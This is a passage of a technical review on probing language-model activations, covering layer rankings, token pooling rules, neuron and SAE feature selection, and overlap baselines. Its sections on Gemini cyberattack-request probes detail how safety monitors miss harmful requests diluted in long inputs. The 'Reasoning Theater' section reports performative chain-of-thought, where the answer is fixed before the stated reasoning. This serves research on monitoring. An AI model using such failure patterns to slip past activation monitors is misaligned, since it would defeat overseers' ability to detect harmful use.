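$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Top-layer agreement compares only the best layers. If $T_k$ is the set of $k$ layers where a family scores highest, the agreement between families $A$ and $B$ is

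$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

The two statistics can differ widely. Suppose two probe families rank ten layers identically except that the top three are in reverse order. Only 3 of the 45 pairs differ, so $\tau$ is 0.87. Both families have the same top three layers, but a different best layer. Now suppose the top three are in the same order and the other seven are reversed. Then 21 pairs differ and $\tau$ falls to 0.07, although the best layer is the same for both families. For two unrelated rankings of ten layers, agreement on the top three would average 0.3.

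Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so ten layers don't provide ten independent comparisons. Two probe families can have a high $\tau$ just because both score poorly in the first few layers and well in later ones. The agreement between two training runs of the same probe family is a useful baseline. If logistic regression trained on one random sample of texts has a $\tau$ of only 0.6 with logistic regression trained on another, then a $\tau$ of 0.6 with an MLP probe doesn't show that the family matters. Tied layers should receive the same rank, with a version of $\tau$ that allows for ties, so that an arbitrary order among them doesn't count as disagreement.

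None of the comparisons between linear and MLP probes described here includes either statistic for layers. Yang and colleagues describe the shape of the profiles, and Jiang gives accuracies for selected layers. Ledneva and colleagues found that the ranking of models was stable, and Henry's $\tau$ compares orders of concepts. These studies therefore show that a nonlinear probe can flatten part of a profile or leave its overall shape intact, but not how often it changes the layer a researcher would name.

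## Token positions and pooling

Two researchers can train the same classifier at the same layer and get different results because they read different tokens. A label such as "French" applies to a whole text, so the probe needs a pooling rule, which either selects one token's activation or combines the activations of all the tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines a probe as $f(X) = g(\phi(X))$, where $X$ contains the activations of all the tokens, $\phi$ is the pooling function and $g$ is the classifier. Both functions limit what the probe can detect, so the pooling rule is part of the probe family.

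Pooling can change a layer profile considerably. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used probes to look for a concept that the prompt had told the model to suppress. At the last token, the concept was easier to detect than in prompts without it, but only in a few early layers. When activations were averaged over all tokens, this difference lasted through nearly the whole network. A prompt that tells a model not to think about something usually names it, so the difference may have lasted simply because the average included the tokens that name the concept.

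### Four pooling rules

Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the activations of a text's tokens at one layer. With a linear score, the four common rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{last}} &= w\cdot h_n + b, \\
s_{\text{mean}} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w\cdot h_t + b, \\
s_{\text{max}} &= \max_t\,(w\cdot h_t) + b, \\
s_{\text{att}} &= \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t) + b, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{q\cdot h_s}}.
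\end{aligned}
$$

The last token is a natural choice for probing in models that process text from left to right, because it is the only one that can receive information from the entire text. An attention probe learns two vectors, a query $q$ that determines each token's weight and a value vector $v$ that determines its score.

The order of pooling and scoring doesn't matter for the mean, but it does for the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens before classifying the result, whereas the formula above scores the tokens first. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $w = (1, -1)$. The token scores are 1 and −1, so their maximum is 1, but the coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 1), which scores 0. The coordinate-wise maximum's score would also change if we rotated the residual stream.

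Attention pooling includes or approximates the other three rules. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean, so *ReLope* (2026) starts training with $q$ near zero. If $q$ is a large multiple of $v$, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, as in maximum pooling. The version in EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* adds a learned weighting toward early or late positions, and a strong enough weighting toward late ones produces a last-token probe.

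### One marked token in 100

Suppose a concept gives one token in a text of 100 a score of 5, while all the other tokens score 0. The mean score is then 0.05, while the maximum is 5. Real scores are noisy, however. If each token's score also includes independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation only tenfold, to 0.1, so the concept raises the mean by half a standard deviation.

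We can set each probe's threshold so that it gives false alarms on 1% of texts without the concept. The mean then detects 3% of the marked texts and the maximum detects 90%. If the concept instead raises every token's score by 0.3, the result reverses:

| Pooling | One token raised by 5 | Every token raised by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3% detected | 75% detected |
| Maximum | 90% detected | 3% detected |

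The two rules also fail differently on longer texts. If we keep the same thresholds but use texts of 10,000 tokens, still with at most one marked token, the mean almost never exceeds its threshold. It therefore gives almost no false alarms but misses nearly every marked text. The maximum still detects most marked texts, but its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 63%, because with more tokens, noise is more likely to push at least one score above the threshold.

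A last-token probe uses only one score, so its false alarm rate stays at 1% regardless of text length. In this example, it can detect the concept only if the last token is the marked one. But in a real model, attention may have carried the information to the last token.

An attention probe's pooling falls between taking the mean and taking the maximum. If the token carrying the signal receives half of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, its exponential $e^{q\cdot h_t}$ must equal the sum of the other 99. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same exponential gives it only about 1% of the weight. An attention probe trained on short texts may therefore miss a brief signal in a long one.

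### Which rule works best

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared these rules on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using probes trained on synthetic prompts and tested on other datasets. Attention pooling did best overall, slightly ahead of the mean and of an average that weights each token by its own probe score. The last token did consistently poorly. The maximum came close to the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where McKenzie and colleagues think a few specific words may have indicated high stakes.

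Other comparisons give mixed results for the last token. EleutherAI tested two small Gemma models and found that the mean generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets, while the last token generally won on the datasets from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* tested whether sentences concern environmental, social or governance matters, and reports that the last token worked best on the environmental task and the coordinate-wise maximum on the social and governance tasks. These differences would make sense if some concepts depend on a few words and others on the whole text.

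Learning the token weights doesn't always help, even though an attention probe can imitate simpler pooling rules. EleutherAI's attention probes mostly outperformed mean pooling when they had eight queries, but results were mixed with one query. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling when one class was much rarer than the other. The probe had to learn how to weight tokens from very few positive examples, and balancing the classes helped substantially.

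A direction fitted at one position may also fail at others. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions at the last token and then took the maximum score over all tokens, accuracy on new texts was lower in every case than with the last token alone. They note that the class averages and covariance can differ between positions. They didn't test directions fitted to all tokens, so their result is evidence against reusing a direction across positions, not against pooling itself.

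### Reading an answer from a chain of thought

Pooling made a much larger difference in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to predict a model's final answer before the model had stated it. The model was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and writes out a chain of thought before answering. It answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. At each point in the response, the attention probe pooled the tokens so far and predicted which option the model would eventually choose. The paper averaged accuracy over the positions in each response and then over questions.

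The attention probe reached 87.98% at its best layer, while a linear probe reached 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, which suggests that the successful probe wasn't just memorising. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a web page about the study, describes the weaker probes as "single-token linear probes". The linear probe therefore didn't pool, whereas the attention probe could use every earlier token.

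The gap shows that the preceding tokens contain information about the answer that a single linear probe can't reliably read from the current token. It doesn't show how that information is distributed. For example, there would be a gap if the answer were perfectly readable at the last token of the question and nowhere else, because the linear probe would perform at chance at almost every position, while the attention probe could use that token throughout the response.

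Suppose instead that the information is spread thinly across the tokens, so that a linear probe is right 32% of the time at any one of them. If the tokens' errors were independent, averaging the scores of 100 tokens would raise accuracy to about 90%. Both arrangements could produce a gap like the one Boppana and colleagues found. Their comparison doesn't include a linear probe with mean pooling, which would help to distinguish the two because it should do well in the second case and poorly in the first.

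Part of the gap may also come from training. Boppana and colleagues chose the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear one. The attention probe was sensitive to the learning rate, and its accuracy fell to 79.48% when the rate was ten times smaller and to 25.49% when it was a hundred times smaller.

A probe can read a model's answer from a single token if the researcher chooses the right one. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before the chain of thought in instruction-tuned models. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along the probes' directions changed the answer in over half of cases. They used other models and tasks, so their result doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's answer can be read at that token. But it shows why a probe's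 failure at arbitrary positions is only weak evidence that the answer can't be read from any single token.

Boppana and colleagues also plotted the attention probe's accuracy through the response. On MMLU-Redux, accuracy was high from the start of the reasoning, well before another language model could infer the answer from the text alone. They call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the probe and the other model both improved gradually. These curves show when the answer becomes readable, but not which token holds it, because the probe at each point can use everything before it.

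### The Gemini probes and long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes all these probes as three steps. The first transforms each token's activation, either leaving it unchanged or passing it through a small MLP. The second gives each transformed activation one or more scores. The third aggregates the scores of all the tokens into a single number. This makes it easier to see how two probes differ. For example, a linear probe and an MLP probe, both with mean pooling, differ in the transformation, while a mean and a maximum of the same token scores differ only in the aggregation.

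The researchers, from Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most probes only on shorter inputs and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. For the long attacks, they inserted a harmful request at the start of a large body of code, at the end or just before the final code repository. The table shows error rates on long inputs and a weighted average over all their tests:

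| Probe | Aggregation | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear | Highest running average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | Weighted average | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | Sum of the maximum for each set of scores | 7.76% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
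| Attention, also trained on long inputs | Weighted average | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |

The effect of aggregation is clearest in the two linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained both with mean pooling and changed only the aggregation at test time. This change replaced missed attacks with false alarms. A version of MultiMax with 20 sets of scores instead of 10 missed no long attacks but gave false alarms on 82.14% of harmless long inputs. These are the same failures as in the example with one marked token.

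In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe gave no false alarms on long inputs and missed most of the attacks. This is the opposite of the "overtriggering on long contexts" they describe, and it fits better with their other explanation, that a weighted average dilutes a short harmful passage. Rolling attention avoids much of this dilution by averaging over short windows, and it raises fewer false alarms than MultiMax, perhaps because one unusual token has less influence on an average.

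The mean and attention scores may still contain information about the missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold using validation data without long inputs, and they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. A lower threshold for long inputs might have recovered some attacks. Training the attention probe on long inputs solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much.

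Attention pooling did well when the training and test data were similar. On 12 public datasets with activations from Gemma 2 9B, it had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression from earlier work. The researchers' own linear probe reached 0.814, a low score they attribute to training settings designed for much larger probes. The linear probe in *Reasoning Theater* may have had a similar disadvantage.

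### Do attention weights locate a concept?

An attention probe assigns a weight to every token, so it is tempting to read the weights as a map of the concept. Sometimes the map looks sensible. On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's probe gave high weights to gender-related words. But a token's effect on the score also depends on its value, $v_t = v \cdot h_t$. If we remove token $t$ from the pool and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the score changes by

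$$s - s_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t\,(v_t - s)}{1-\alpha_t},$$

where $s$ is the original score without the offset $b$. Suppose one token has weight 0.8 and value 1, and another has weight 0.2 and value 6. The score is 2. Removing the first token raises it to 6, and removing the second lowers it to 1. The token with four times the weight is therefore evidence against the concept in this text, relative to the other token.

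Concentrated attention weights aren't good evidence that a concept has a precise location. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that, in one small model, attention pooling often concentrated on a single token and performed worse than a version without the softmax. EleutherAI found that the weights generally became more spread out as the number of queries increased. The weights can therefore be more or less concentrated for reasons unrelated to the concept.

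Deleting tokens is a more direct test. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) measures how far a prediction falls when the highest-ranked tokens are masked, and how far it recovers when they are restored. The drop should be larger than after removing the same number of random tokens. For an attention probe, a researcher can remove activations from the pool to test which positions the probe relies on, or change words in the text and run the model again to test where the information came from. These positions may differ, because the activation at a full stop can carry information about the sentence before it.

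A random baseline isn't always enough to test pooling weights. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) examines a medical image model with learned pooling weights, whose tokens are patches of the image. When the nodule to be classified was in the centre, removing the highest-weighted tokens reduced the model's score from 0.874 to 0.721, while removing random tokens reduced it to 0.827. But removing the central tokens reduced it most, to 0.647, so the weights might have reflected only how close each token was to the centre.

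Shifting the images distinguished between these explanations. Removing the central tokens no longer lowered the score, but removing the highest-weighted tokens still reduced it from 0.852 to 0.666. The highest-weighted tokens covered 69% of the nodule, compared with 25% for random tokens, so the weights had shifted with the nodule.

The same test would work for text. A researcher could insert a French sentence at different places in an English document and check whether the highest weights move with it. Deleting the highest-weighted tokens should lower the French score more than deleting random tokens or tokens at a fixed position. The long inputs from Kramár and colleagues would also work, because the position of each inserted harmful request is known. Repeating the test with several training runs would show whether the highest weights consistently fall on the same tokens or vary among tokens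 that carry the same information.

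## Methods for selecting neurons and features

Once a researcher has chosen a layer and a pooling rule, each text yields one vector with thousands of coordinates. A probe trained on all of them can show that French is readable from the layer, but not which neurons make it readable. A common way to find out is to allow the probe only $k$ of the layer's $d$ neurons and look for the set that predicts the concept best:

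$$C^\star = \arg\max_{C\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\},\ |C|\le k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_C\big(y_n\mid a_{n,C}\big).$$

Here $a_{n,C}$ contains the activations of the neurons in $C$ for text $n$, and $p_C$ is a probe fitted to those neurons alone. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) states the problem in this form and computes the sum over held-out data. Accuracy could replace the likelihood.

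Finding the set of neurons of a given size that best predicts a concept is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so it has about 92 billion possible sets of three. Researchers mostly use approximate methods to select neurons, then fit a new logistic regression to those neurons.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The quickest shortcut is to give each neuron a score and keep the top $k$. The simplest score is the absolute mean difference, $|\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j}|$.

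The F-statistic compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. For two classes with $n_1$ and $n_0$ texts,

$$F_j = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}\cdot\frac{(\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j})^2}{s_j^2},$$

where $s_j^2$ is the neuron's variance within the classes. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its mean difference by ten but leaves $F_j$ unchanged. On standardised activations, the two scores rank the neurons identically.

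Mutual information between the label and one neuron's activation also detects relationships that don't shift the average. Suppose half the texts are French, and a neuron is near 0 in French texts but near +1 or −1 in the others, equally often. Its mean difference is zero, but its mutual information with the label is one bit, the maximum for this label. A high score like this is of little use if the final probe is linear, because logistic regression on that neuron would do no better than guessing.

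### A redundant neuron

None of these scores accounts for what the other neurons already provide. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Neuron A's average is 2 higher in French texts than in others. Neuron A′ is a noisy copy of A, with a gap of 1.9. Neuron B has a gap of only 1, but its noise is independent of theirs. With Gaussian activations and equally common classes, the best linear probe has accuracy $\Phi(D/2)$, where

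$$D^2 = \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

For $k=2$, the mean difference selects A and A′. Because A′ is just A with added noise, it adds no information about French, so $D$ is 2 and accuracy is 84%, the same as for A alone. Using A and B instead gives $D=\sqrt5$ and 87% accuracy.

A′ is useless in a small set of neurons meant to predict French, but it belongs on a list of neurons that carry information about French. Gurnee and colleagues note that a search for the sparsest probe may leave out important neurons because they are redundant, so listing them all would require repeated rounds of pruning.

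### Ranking by a trained probe's weights

Another approach is to train a probe on all the neurons, usually with an L1 penalty, and rank them by the absolute size of their weights. The elastic net adds an L2 penalty:

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid a_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

The L1 term favours a few neurons, while the L2 term spreads weight across neurons that vary together, which can change which neurons are selected. In the example with A, A′ and B, LDA gives weights of 2, 0 and 1, so the top two neurons are A and B. Adding 1 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty, changes the weights to 0.71, 0.61 and 0.50, so the top two become A and A′. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distrust rankings by weight for this reason, and because the weights depend on each neuron's variance.

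In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used the elastic net on ELMo, BERT and two other early models. They counted every coordinate of every layer's output as a neuron, which makes 9,984 in BERT. They ranked these neurons and retrained the probe on more and more of them until its accuracy was within half a point of the full probe's. In BERT, this took 400 neurons for parts of speech and 1,500 for CCG supertagging, which labels each word's grammatical role in detail. With a tolerance of two points, the numbers fell to 250 and 698, so the size of a "minimal" set depends heavily on the tolerance.

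Selecting coordinates also made the probe less prone to memorising. Its selectivity for parts of speech in BERT rose from 14 to 32 points, with only a small loss of accuracy. But the ranking was much more informative for some tasks than for others. When Durrani and colleagues kept the top 20% of coordinates and set the rest to zero, part-of-speech accuracy was 90%, compared with 28% for a random 20%. For CCG supertagging, the figures were 75% and 71%. The researchers think information about complex tasks is spread redundantly across the network, which would make most large sets of coordinates about equally good.

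### Greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier

Greedy selection starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron improves the probe most. In the example, it picks A and then B, since A′ adds nothing once A is in the set. However, selecting 50 of the 768 coordinates in one BERT layer this way would require training more than 37,000 probes.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this by using a probe that they need to fit only once. For each value $v$ of a concept, such as past or present tense, they model the activations as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then gives

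$$p(v\mid a) \propto p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(a\mid\mu_v,\Sigma_v).$$

Deleting the other entries from $\mu_v$ and the corresponding rows and columns from $\Sigma_v$ gives the probe for a subset of coordinates, so one fit on the whole vector supplies a probe for every subset. Each value $v$ has its own covariance, so the boundaries between values can be curved. A Bayesian prior keeps the covariance estimates usable when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

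They applied the method to grammatical properties in 36 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT. On average, about 35 of the 768 coordinates were enough, and adding more helped little. For fastText, about 10 were enough. Two BERT coordinates largely separated the English past and present tenses, though these are coordinates of a layer's output, not neurons in the strict sense.

The method's weakness is its assumption that activations are Gaussian. Adding a coordinate can't reduce the true mutual information, but the estimates began to fall after a certain number of coordinates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the highest estimate for any subset they examined. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms that the Gaussian model causes the declines and replaces it with a probe that shares one set of parameters across all subsets. That probe generally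 outperformed ranking by linear weights, but it was less accurate than a separate probe for each subset.

Greedy selection can also miss a good pair whose members are weak on their own. Suppose the layer has two more neurons, X and Y, with gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 and a correlation of 0.95 within each class. Each gives 60% accuracy alone. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of their shared noise and raises accuracy to 94%. But greedy selection picks A first, then B, because B improves the probe more than X or Y would at that step. The resulting pair gives 87% accuracy.

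### Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues propose two methods that evaluate many neurons together. In one, adaptive thresholding, the researcher trains an elastic-net probe on a large set of neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on them, and repeats this until few are left. Retraining lets the remaining weights adjust after the other neurons are removed. With a weak penalty, this method would select X and Y, whose LDA weights are 10 and −10, compared with 2 for A. It also gives results for many values of $k$ in a single run.

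Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set and can prove that it has found it. Let $z_j$ be 1 if neuron $j$ is in the set and 0 otherwise, and let $c(z)$ be the lowest penalised hinge loss that a linear SVM can reach with that set. The problem is then to minimise $c(z)$ subject to $\sum_j z_j \le k$. Extended to fractional values of $z$, the function $c$ is convex, so every set $z^{(t)}$ that the algorithm tries gives a lower bound on the loss of all the others:

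$$c(z) \ge c\big(z^{(t)}\big) + \nabla c\big(z^{(t)}\big)\cdot\big(z - z^{(t)}\big).$$

Each bound is a cutting plane. The algorithm finds the set with the lowest loss allowed by the planes so far, fits an SVM to it, and adds a new plane. When the lower bound reaches the loss of the best set found, no other set can have a lower loss.

The guarantee applies to the training loss at one penalty strength, not to accuracy on new texts. To keep the search manageable, Gurnee and colleagues considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped the search after 60 seconds, a limit they often reached. Such a shortlist might exclude X and Y because their mean differences are small.

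### Sparse probes in seven Pythia models

The main study of these methods on language models is still the one by Gurnee and colleagues. They probed for over 100 concepts, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that have the concept) and recall (the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags). The table shows averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each combination:

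| Selection method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 4 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The five methods' scores never differ by more than two points, although their running times differ by a factor of 180. L1 weights do worst with one neuron and best with eight. That fits the redundancy example, since accounting for other neurons helps only when the set has more than one. The comparison may understate how much the methods differ, because they all chose from a shortlist of at most 1,024 neurons with large mean differences. The methods may also have chosen different neurons despite their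 similar scores.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference for very fast or large experiments, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing for anyone who needs a formal guarantee and has the computing time. They also suggest combining methods, using a fast one to find promising layers and neurons and an optimal one to refine and check the result.

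They also tested whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. For compound words such as "social security", they multiplied the activations of early layers in Pythia 1B by random matrices and trained single-coordinate probes on the results. The best 50 neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 random directions did. Usually one to five neurons stood out, and many others still predicted quite well. This is evidence that the network tends to align these concepts with neurons, though their choice of negative examples made the task easy.

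When one neuron predicts a concept poorly and several predict it well, the concept may be in superposition, or it may combine other concepts that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" might combine them. They also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a probe for "living female soccer player" could need three neurons even if each one represents its own concept perfectly.

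The number of neurons needed for a concept also varies with model size. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may split a general concept into several specific ones. For example, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one neuron for words in capitals.

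Some concepts were not represented by any small set of neurons. Sparse probes did poorly at distinguishing true statements of fact from false ones, and performance kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons and 90% accuracy at the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues think that even this probe detected the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. Prefixes and suffixes weren't sparsely represented either, perhaps because the token embedding already contains that information.

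A neuron that predicts a fact well doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. Disabling individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, hardly affected the model's ability to answer questions about these facts. The model may have computed the fact earlier, with the neuron only responding to it, or other neurons may have carried the same information.

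### Selecting SAE features

The same methods work on sparse autoencoder features. An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space. Such features are attractive for the residual stream because there is no reason to expect its own coordinates to match concepts. To select features, a researcher applies the same methods used for neurons to the entries of $z$. For example, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) ranks features by mean difference, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks them by the mutual information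 between a feature's firing and the label.

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features or more, so chance findings are a serious problem. Suppose none of 73,728 features is related to French, and each follows a normal distribution. With 50 French texts and 50 others, the largest mean difference would typically be about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly as large as B's true gap. Real features are mostly zero, so the exact figure would differ. A researcher who selects features on all the data before splitting off a test set will overestimate the probe's accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by repeating the selection on each training fold during cross-validation.

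### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features match the concepts a model represents, a probe that uses a few of them should learn well from scarce or noisy data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They ranked features by how much their mean activation at the last token differed between the two classes, then trained L1-penalised logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe on the original activations, including L2-penalised logistic regression and an MLP.

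Kantamneni and colleagues chose one method per dataset by its validation score and recorded that method's test score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on test data would have favored whichever group had more probes to choose from. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the highest validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not improve the average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were deliberately flipped, an SAE probe did worse than logistic regression.

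SAE probes also generalised worse when the test data changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Someone who used this feature to locate the concept of a living room would have found only the English phrase for it.

Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using the maximum of each feature over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on 60 datasets. The pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, whereas last-token SAE probes had won on only 2.2%. Once the baselines included attention probes, the pooled probes won on only 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparing probes that used every token with baselines that used only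 the last.

SAE features helped reveal faults in the datasets, although ordinary probes could usually reveal the same ones. A feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 fired mostly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression also responded to punctuation. The SAE did better on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the vote of three language models contradicted a quarter of the labels in a sample. On the disputed examples, a single SAE feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

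The disagreement over SAE probes isn't fully settled. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes outperformed baselines that used only the last token. Both groups examined pooling, so its presence alone can't explain why they disagree, according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). The choice of baselines matters, but we could attribute the whole disagreement to it only if both studies used the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

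At least part of the reason for these poor results seems to lie in the SAEs themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known directions. This removed one possible explanation, that language models don't store concepts as the sparse linear directions SAEs are designed to find. Probing with SAE features still worked poorly, and no type of SAE recovered the directions perfectly.

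*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also used artificial data with known features, some much rarer than others. The best type of SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave similarly, the lack of an SAE feature for a rare concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

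They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting values. Probes on a few features from these restricted SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A feature can therefore predict a concept well even if the SAE has learned little about how the model represents it.

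## Whether selection methods agree on the important neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found that five selection methods produced sparse probes of nearly equal accuracy, but the methods may have picked different neurons. If they did, a list of "French neurons" would depend on the method as well as the model. The simplest check is to compare how much the lists overlap with how much they would overlap by chance.

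### Overlap by chance

Suppose two researchers each choose $M$ of a layer's $N$ neurons at random. Each neuron on one list has a probability of $M/N$ of being on the other, so the lists share $M^2/N$ neurons on average. For $r$ lists, the expected number of neurons that appear on all of them is

$$E_r = N\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{r}.$$

If lists of 100 neurons were chosen at random from 768, two lists would share about 13 neurons on average, and three lists would have about 1.7 neurons common to all three. The standard deviation for two lists is about 3, so unrelated lists would rarely share more than 20. Two random lists of 10 would share only 0.13 neurons on average, so even two neurons in common would be surprising.

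Some papers instead report intersection over union, the number of shared neurons divided by the number on at least one list. This gives lower figures than the share of neurons in common. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 50 have an intersection over union of 50/150, or 0.33, and two random lists score about 0.07.

These baselines assume that a method is equally likely to pick any neuron, but a method that is sensitive to scale may pick the residual stream's few very large coordinates for almost any concept. It therefore also helps to compare lists for unrelated concepts in the same layer. If a list for French shares 40 neurons with a list for past tense, an overlap of 40 between two methods' French lists isn't evidence that the methods have found neurons specific to French.

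Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared lists of 100 coordinates in multilingual BERT, each taken from a different ranking. The three rankings used the weights of a linear probe, greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier, and the difference between class means. They call the last method Probeless because it requires no training. For a concept with more than two values, it sums the absolute differences between class means over all pairs of values.

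In every setting tested, the three lists had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance. The linear and mean-difference lists usually overlapped most. The mean-difference lists were the most consistent across languages. For example, those for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 neurons in layer 7.

The Gaussian lists rarely matched across languages, which Antverg and Belinkov suggest may be a weakness. But if several neurons are redundant, small differences in the data could make greedy selection choose a different one in each language.

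In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the neuron lists from the mean-difference method overlapped at least as much as chance for every pair of settings, including pairs with different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov think this may be because some neurons encode several attributes. The overlap could also come from coordinates with large values.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Before this study, researchers usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that had produced it. Suppose probes A and B each produce a ranking, and we train both probes on the top 50 neurons of each ranking, and on 50 random neurons:

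| | A's ranking | B's ranking | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 93% | 88% |
| Probe B | 80% | 85% | 60% |

Both probes do better with B's ranking than with A's. A's ranking seems better in the usual comparison, where A scores 90% and B scores 85%, only because probe A is a better classifier. Probe A does nearly as well with random neurons.

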